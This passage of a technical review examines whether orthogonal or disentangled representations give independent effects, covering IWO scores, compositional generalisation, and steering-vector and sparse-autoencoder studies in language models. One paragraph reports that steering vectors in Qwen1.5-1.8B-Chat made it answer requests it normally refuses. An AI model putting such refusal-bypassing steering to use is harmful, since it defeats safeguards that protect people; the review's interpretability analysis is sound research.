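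The method finds these axes by reading out the factor, so they correspond to probes rather than feature directions. For "cat" and "happy", it would find the lines along their two probes.

Let factor $j$ have axes $b_1, \dots, b_R$ and factor $k$ have axes $b'_1, \dots, b'_{R'}$, all of length 1. The unweighted overlap between the two subspaces is

$$O = \frac{1}{\min(R, R')} \sum_{l,m} (b_l \cdot b'_m)^2$$

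It is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For two lines it is the squared cosine. Geyer and colleagues then weight each term by importance and subtract the total from 1, which gives the importance-weighted orthogonality, or IWO:

$$\text{IWO} = 1 - \sum_{l,m} \sqrt{\alpha_l\,\alpha'_m}\,(b_l \cdot b'_m)^2$$

For example, suppose one factor lies in the plane of the first two coordinate axes, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and another lies in the plane of $e_2$ and $e_3$. The planes share only the $e_2$ axis, so $O = 1/2$ whatever the two factors' weights on $e_2$ are. IWO does depend on these weights, because the only non-zero term in its sum is the square root of their product.

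| Weight of $e_2$ for the first factor | Weight of $e_2$ for the second factor | Unweighted overlap | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A companion score, importance-weighted rank (IWR), measures how few dimensions each factor uses. IWR is 1 if all the importance is on one axis and 0 if the importance is spread equally over the whole code.

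### Tests on synthetic codes

Geyer and colleagues first tested the scores on artificial codes in which they had chosen each factor's subspace. In one test, each of five factors was a polynomial function of its own two coordinates in a ten-dimensional code. In another, each factor used five of the ten coordinates, so the factors' coordinates overlapped. The researchers then randomly rotated the codes.

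| Coordinates per factor | Rotated | Disentanglement | Completeness | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10, not shared | No | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 2 of 10, not shared | Yes | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 5 of 10, shared | No | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 5 of 10, shared | Yes | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 5 of 250, not shared | No | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 250, not shared | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

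Rotation lowered the DCI scores sharply but left IWO and IWR unchanged. IWO was also accurate when the factors overlapped. In the shared case, two factors have on average two of their five equally important coordinates in common, so the correct value is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. The measured value was 0.61.

### Trained autoencoders

The main experiment used 2,160 ten-dimensional representations from variational autoencoders, whose codes roughly follow a normal distribution. The representations covered six image datasets, six types of autoencoder, six strengths of regularisation and ten random seeds. Geyer and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict the factors from the codes: logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron (a small neural network) and a random forest (a collection of decision trees). They then measured how well each score correlated with the accuracy of these models. The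 table shows the correlations averaged over datasets and autoencoder types.

| Score | Logistic regression | Perceptron | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWO | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| IWR | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| DCI completeness | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.56 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.51 |

IWO did best for logistic regression and the perceptron. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights makes the same predictions before and after a rotation of the code, because rotating the weights in the same way leaves both their dot products with the code and the penalty unchanged. A score that falls when the code rotates therefore penalises a change that doesn't affect this model's predictions.

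A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so a random forest does benefit from alignment with the axes, and the DCI disentanglement score predicted its accuracy better than IWO did. The gap was largest for Shapes3D, a collection of simple three-dimensional scenes, where the correlation was 0.88 for disentanglement and 0.13 for IWO. IWO also failed in some cases with the perceptron, where its average correlation with accuracy was −0.28 for the autoencoder type β-TCVAE and −0.25 for a coloured version of dSprites.

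The individual correlations are noisy. Geyer and colleagues averaged the ten seeds at each regularisation strength, so each correlation rests on six points and must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. For logistic regression, IWO's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.99. The correlations also measure only how well a score identifies a good regularisation strength, not how well it ranks individual models.

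Smaller samples affected some of these results. The researchers repeated the analysis with 50% and 10% of smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and judged IWO resilient. Its correlation with random forest accuracy stayed at about 0.95 for β-TCVAE, but for FactorVAE, another type of model, it fell from 0.95 to 0.72 with 50% of the data and 0.56 with 10%.

### Whether usefulness follows orthogonality

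Geyer and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of a representation may be more closely related to orthogonality than to disentanglement. Their experiments support this only in part, because orthogonality without importance weights was a poor predictor, which they call "a questionable contender at best". Its average correlation was 0.21 for random forests and 0.35 for logistic regression, the latter barely above the disentanglement score's 0.28.

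IWO also depends on how accurately the networks can recover the factors. When they can't predict a factor fully, Geyer and colleagues spread the unexplained share of the error equally over all dimensions as extra importance. If two factors lie on separate axes of a ten-dimensional code, their IWO is 1 with perfect recovery. By the formula, it falls to 0.73 if 10% of the error remains for each factor and to 0.46 if 30% remains, although the axes are still at right angles. Since the prediction task is to recover the same factors, part of the correlation between IWO and accuracy follows from the definition. A comparison with the DCI informativeness score would have shown how much, but the correlation tables do not include one.

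The adjustment makes IWO better at detecting lost factors. If a ten-dimensional code keeps one factor on a single axis and loses the other nine, the average IWO is about 0.14, whereas the DCI disentanglement score can be perfect.

Another test of usefulness is whether a model can recognise new combinations of familiar factors. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives the example of a network that has learned from blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares and must then identify a yellow circle. Existing models generally did badly on such tasks. Their performance correlated with most disentanglement scores, but most strongly with the paper's two new scores, which assign each factor to a single coordinate. One measures how well that coordinate alone predicts the factor, and the other measures how much accuracy falls without it.

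This is evidence that alignment with the axes can matter, though the study predates IWO and so could not compare the two. Mahon and colleagues also argue that if a factor may use several neurons, finding those neurons could require checking exponentially many subsets. That is a real difficulty for someone inspecting neurons one by one, but with labelled factors a linear probe can find the direction without such a search.

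### Why new combinations can require right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh give a theoretical reason for orthogonality. They consider linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of two-valued concepts. They prove that if each classifier works on every combination and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from, then the activation vectors must be sums of one vector per concept, and the directions of different concepts must be orthogonal.

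To see why, suppose the activation vector is $(0, 0)$ with neither feature, $(1, 0)$ with "cat", $(0.6, 0.8)$ with "happy" and $(1.6, 0.8)$ with both. A classifier for "cat" learns from every combination except "happy" alone. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which runs halfway between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The classifier therefore labels every point with a first coordinate above 0.5 as "cat", wrongly including the unseen point $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the "happy" direction were $(0, 1)$, the unseen point would be $(0, 1)$ and the same classifier would label it correctly. Rotating all the points together would not change either result, so this task requires the two directions to be orthogonal but not aligned with the axes.

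The probe $(1, -0.75)$ reads the factor perfectly even though the directions overlap, and a classifier trained on all four combinations would learn it. Orthogonality matters here because the classifier is trained on only some of them.

The evidence from trained models is less direct. Uselis and colleagues tested pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINO, by training classifiers on 10% of the combinations and testing them on unseen ones. The average absolute cosine between directions of different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. However, they related accuracy on new combinations to an $R^2$ score, not to the cosines. This score is the share of variation in the activations that a sum of one vector per concept can explain. Models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate, but a high $R^2$ does not require right angles. The activations in the "cat"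 and "happy" example are exact sums, so they would have an $R^2$ of 1 even though the two vectors have a cosine of 0.6. The correlation therefore supports the requirement that the vectors add up, but does not test the requirement that they be orthogonal.

### Known factors in transformers

Applying IWO to a language model would require labels for every factor and a much longer chain of projections. On ten-dimensional codes, each IWO run took seven minutes on average, compared with four for DCI. With thousands of dimensions, one would have to remove many dimensions at each step. Other researchers still use older scores. Joshi and colleagues did not include IWO among the scores they tested in 2026, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* applies DCI scores to language-model features.

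The unweighted overlap $O$ appears under another name in Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and combined the processes' outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total, while tracking every joint state takes 242. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in a 120-dimensional transformer.

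Shai and colleagues found each factor's subspace by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, then taking the principal components of the resulting activations. The overlap between the leading planes of different factors fell markedly during training for all ten pairs. The trained activations mostly occupied 11 dimensions, where random planes would have an average overlap of about 0.18, so a value near zero is evidence that training separated the factors. A small overlap would be less informative if the activations had filled all 120 dimensions, where random planes would have an average overlap of only $2/120$, or 0.017.

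They also compared dimension counts. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, which they interpreted as approximate orthogonality. This check is weaker than the overlap measure, because the two counts match whenever the subspaces are linearly independent, whatever the angles between them.

The transformers were also biased toward representing the factors separately when the factors were not fully separable. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which made accurate prediction depend on relations between the five processes. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, and used more dimensions only later, as their predictions of the noisy data improved.

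## Whether orthogonal features can be changed independently

If two feature directions are orthogonal, adding one to the activations doesn't change the component along the other. Steering one feature can still alter the other's effect on the output, because later layers can turn orthogonal changes in the activations into the same change in behaviour.

### How later layers respond to steering

Let $F$ be the function that the later layers compute, from the activation vector $h$ to outputs such as the scores of possible next tokens. For a small added vector $v$,

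$$F(h + v) \approx F(h) + Jv$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of $h$. The smallest example has two coordinates and one output, with $J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are orthogonal, but each raises the output by 1. The vector $(1, -1)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 0)$ but has no effect at all.

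In general, the dot product between the effects of two vectors is

$$(Jv_1) \cdot (Jv_2) = v_1^{\top} J^{\top} J\, v_2$$

Orthogonal vectors are guaranteed to have orthogonal effects only if $J^{\top}J$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the later layers respond equally strongly to every direction.

Forcing steering vectors to be orthogonal can even create side effects. Suppose two outputs measure how formal and how polite a text is, and

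$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $(1, 0)$ raises formality by 1 and politeness by 0.5. The vector that raises only formality is $(4/3, -2/3)$, and the one that raises only politeness is $(-2/3, 4/3)$. The cosine between these two vectors is −0.8.

A change of coordinates can alter the cosine between two steering vectors without altering their effects, so one can't infer the effects from the cosine without knowing $J$.

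A cosine near 1 can predict that two features will interfere, although a cosine near zero can't rule interference out. Two vectors of equal length that point in almost the same direction have almost the same effect, unless the later layers respond unusually strongly to the small difference between them.

The Jacobian $J$ also implies that a steering vector is not unique, since adding any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ leaves the approximate output unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that a vector's success at steering does not show that the model represents the trait along that vector. Their proof needs $J$ to have a lower rank than the number of dimensions, which isn't guaranteed because a language model has more possible tokens than dimensions. $J$ also differs between prompts, and $v_0$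 would have to satisfy $Jv_0 = 0$ for all of them. In practice, it may be enough that the outputs hardly respond to $v_0$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each trait, they estimated one steering vector as a difference in means and another as the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts steered with them always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in average trait score.

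The similar scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because two vectors that hardly affect a trait would also produce them. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing a vector reverses its effect in the linear approximation. Three of the ten cosines were negative, so the signs of the principal components had not been matched to the differences in means. If the vectors had strong effects, some principal components should have shifted the trait in the wrong direction and produced large differences in scores. The differences were all small, which suggests that many of the vectors had little effect.

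### Over 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

A 2024 experiment with the language model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat offers clearer evidence, because the vectors visibly changed the model's answers. Adding one vector at layer 8 made the model answer in Python code, even to requests it would normally have refused. The researcher then used gradient descent to find other vectors that led to similar activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the previous ones. Over 800 of these vectors made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in other languages such as JavaScript. Later vectors mostly produced refusals, or answers to requests that the model should have refused.

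One possible explanation is that all these vectors contain a little of a single "write code" direction. For any set of orthogonal vectors, the squared cosines with one fixed direction add up to at most 1, so 800 orthogonal vectors can't all have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, with the same direction. In the model's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022, so a cosine of 0.035 would look like chance.

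Such a small cosine could still matter because the vectors were long. The original vector had length 7, while the orthogonal ones were around 20 long and stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to 7. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the shared direction. If only this component mattered, averaging the vectors would preserve it, so the average should also produce code. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 produced a refusal. Averages of many vectors produced code only after the researcher scaled them up, so a single direction with a linear effect doesn't explain the results.

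The non-linear layers in between more likely bring the different changes together. In a follow-up test with another prompt, steering the model with different coding vectors produced activations at layer 16 that had high cosines with one another, while steering with random vectors produced low cosines. The high cosines are partly by design, since the search optimised for similar activations at layer 16, though on a different prompt.

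The experiment shows that orthogonal steering vectors can have nearly the same effect. It doesn't show that the model stores "write code" along 800 directions, because gradient descent may have found vectors that never occur in the model's own activations.

### Disentangled features with side effects

Sparse autoencoder features can also score well on disentanglement and still have side effects when changed. For *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar that let them control voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science as a subject from 0 to 1 by choosing which sentences to include.

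They first used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept, they picked the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it in the training data. They then averaged these features' correlations with their concepts on test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated. The MCC is 1 if each concept has a single feature that tracks it perfectly. All the autoencoders scored well below 1 and below linear probes trained on the labels.

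The DCI scores showed why. Disentanglement and informativeness were high, meaning that most features responded to only one concept and the features together contained all the information. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe typically brought little improvement after about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering a feature to change mainly its own concept, though perhaps not in every context.

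To test this, they chose one feature for each value of each concept, such as "past tense" or "science". They chose the features by their estimated effect on a probe in the final layer, because the features that best detect a concept often aren't the ones that best control it. They then set each feature to five times its maximum activation and measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the size of the change in value $i$ when steering the feature for value $j$, the two scores are

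$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{\Delta_{ii}}{\sum_j \Delta_{ij}}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{\Delta_{ii}}{\sum_j \Delta_{ji}}$$

The sums leave out values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Independence is high if other features have little effect on value $i$, and selectivity is high if the feature for $i$ has little effect on other values. The averages for a training correlation of 0.1 were:

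| Autoencoder | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sparse shift | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of activation vectors. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Each sum covers seven to nine of the four concepts' 11 values, so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. The most selective features scored much higher, from 0.74 to 1.21. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 made little difference in most cases.

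The final-layer probes did no better than chance on concepts other than their own, so confusion between concepts in ordinary sentences doesn't explain the side effects. But that check doesn't cover activations as extreme as those steering can produce.

Mueller and colleagues also distinguish independence from what they call disjointness. Two features are independent if steering one leaves the other's concept unchanged. They are disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects:

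$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \Delta_{\text{first}} + \Delta_{\text{second}}$$

Here the changes keep their signs. Steering both features had almost exactly the predicted effect, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces (with a cosine near zero) but still affect one another's concepts.

The additivity test shows that the response was close to linear, which helps predict the result of combined edits. It doesn't establish separate subspaces, because linear later layers would give $J(v_1 + v_2) = Jv_1 + Jv_2$ for any two vectors, even identical ones. The low selectivity scores are good evidence that disentanglement scores don't predict clean steering, but testing the role of orthogonality requires changing the angles between the steering vectors.

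### Making personality vectors orthogonal

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares vectors for three sets of personality traits in three families of language models. The vectors for the Big Five traits and for the Myers–Briggs types were nearly orthogonal, with an effective rank of 97–99% of the maximum. Those for an ad hoc collection of traits reached only 85%. The researchers then applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which goes through the vectors in order and subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones. This removed all the overlap but produced "negligible behavioral change". The ad hoc set is the better test of whether removing overlap affects behavior, because the procedure hardly alters the vectors in the other two sets and so should change little there.

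In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) estimated vectors for the Big Five traits in LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B. The vectors overlapped substantially, and they made them exactly orthogonal with a method that treats all five alike. They then steered each trait up and down, and a language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five vectors. The side effect is the largest absolute change in any other trait.

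| Model | Steering vectors | Change in the intended trait | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Orthogonalisation reduced the average side effect by 7% in one model and 15% in the other, but the side effects remained about as large as the intended changes. In Ministral, the neuroticism vector hardly changed neuroticism but shifted another trait by more than a point, both before and after orthogonalisation.

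Some of these side effects may come from the traits rather than the vectors. An answer that sounds calm and sociable would get a low rating for neuroticism and a high one for extraversion, whatever produced it. The steering also caused large changes, given that the largest possible difference is 4. Changes this large are well outside the range where a linear approximation is reliable, and they could hide differences between the vectors.

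Bhandari and colleagues report that orthogonality also reduced fluency for every trait compared with an earlier baseline. For openness, fluency dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 when they steered up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered down. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, and therefore separated only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. Both studies suggest that the shared components help the model produce coherent text.

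*PERSONA* (2026) reports a more optimistic finding, that personality vectors are causally independent when several traits are steered together. However, its vectors for opposing traits have strongly negative cosines, so the finding isn't evidence that orthogonality produces independence.

### When cosines predict the effects of steering

In other experiments, the cosines did help predict the effects of steering. In the speech model that Kuli studied, the cosine between two estimates of the "angry" direction was only 0.05 higher than the cosine between "angry" and the closest other emotion. This margin was 0.01 for "happy" and 0.58 for "sad". The margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. The comparison involves only four emotions, but it fits the expectation that vectors with a high cosine have similar effects.

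In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested the link on a larger scale. In three models that generate both text and images, they estimated one steering vector for each concept from pairs of sentences and another from pairs of images. They then used the text vectors to steer images and the image vectors to steer text. Their recovery score is a transferred vector's steering success divided by that of the vector estimated in the target medium.

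Transfer worked for most concepts, such as emotion and age, but not for left and right. Across seven concepts, three ranges of layers and three models, recovery had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the cosine between the text and image vectors. For steering images with text vectors in the model UniAR, the correlation was 0.76. The 63 data points aren't independent, because they include each concept at three ranges of layers in the same model, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance level suggests.

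Emu3.5 was an exception. The cosines between its text and image vectors were close to zero for every concept except colour, yet text vectors steered images slightly better than image vectors did, with an average recovery of 1.10. The score is high partly because the image vectors were weak. Even so, nearly orthogonal vectors changed the same concept in the same direction. Vectors with higher cosines were more likely to have similar effects, but vectors with cosines near zero could have similar effects too.

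### Training a model around nearly orthogonal features

The strongest evidence that orthogonality can help comes from a model whose later layers had adapted to it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions, much as OrtSAE does. They then inserted each autoencoder into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems with the decoder fixed.

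They also derived an upper limit on the side effects of changing one feature. Let $N$ be the number of features and $\mu$ the mean squared cosine between them. If $K$ features are active with variance $\sigma^2$ and the edit has size $\delta$, the average squared error in the output probabilities is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A \rVert^2 (N-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $A$ describes how the features affect the output and $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Lower overlap therefore gives a tighter limit. But the proof assumes that the model reads each feature with a probe along the feature's own direction. This is the case in which the leakage terms equal the direction cosines, and real later layers need not work this way.

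The limit is also loose for large dictionaries. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that $(N-1)\mu$ is at least 27, however the directions are arranged. The theorem can't guarantee small side effects at that size, so the case for orthogonality depends on the experiments.

In the main experiment, Miller and colleagues identified 12 features for male first names and swapped one name for another in 30 mathematics problems, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems hardly changed. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responded to aquariums, and the model solved the problem but wrote about Aquaman.

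The rise from 62.2% to 74.9% shows that the intended change succeeded more often, but not that it had fewer side effects. Two other measures track side effects more directly. One is the share of the original answer that reappears, in the same order, in the edited one. The other is the difference between the sets of features active in the two answers.

| Penalty | Text preserved (higher is better) | Difference in active features (lower is better) |
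|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Only the strictest penalty did better than no penalty, and the gains were small. The difference in active features also fell with the strictest penalty when Miller and colleagues swapped animals or locations. The results suggest that orthogonality can make edits somewhat more isolated if the rest of the model adapts to it. They don't show that orthogonal directions in an ordinary model have separate effects. They also don't cover edits to quantities that affect the answer, since a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

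Orthogonalisation can also help without any change to the network when it corrects an estimation error, as it probably did for the "necktie" CAV.

### Accurate directions that cannot remove a feature

Changing a feature independently also requires a direction that affects the feature, and a high cosine with the feature's true direction doesn't guarantee that effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The network represented 22 well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained two sparse autoencoders on the network's activations, one with four active features per input and one with 13, and matched each true feature to the closest decoder direction.

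With four active features, all 22 true features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the matched autoencoder features, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. With 13 active features, 18 true features had a match, and three of the matched features were never active. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts all 17 inactive matches out of 22. Only one of those 17 is described as passing the 0.90 threshold.

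The sign explains the near-perfect but inactive matches. The network stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned only one direction for each pair. The autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so the learned feature was active for one member of the pair and zero for the other.

These directions could still be used for steering. When Bal pushed along one of them in reverse, the output for the missing feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The side effects were small even though the two features in the pair had a cosine of almost −1. Pushing towards one feature reduces the reading of the other, but the network's final ReLU keeps an inactive feature at zero, so the interference would appear only if the other feature were active. Heavily overlapping directions can therefore sometimes have separate effects.

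Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, estimating each concept's direction as a difference in means. Only seven concepts matched a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the seven matched features was never active on the test prompts for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.
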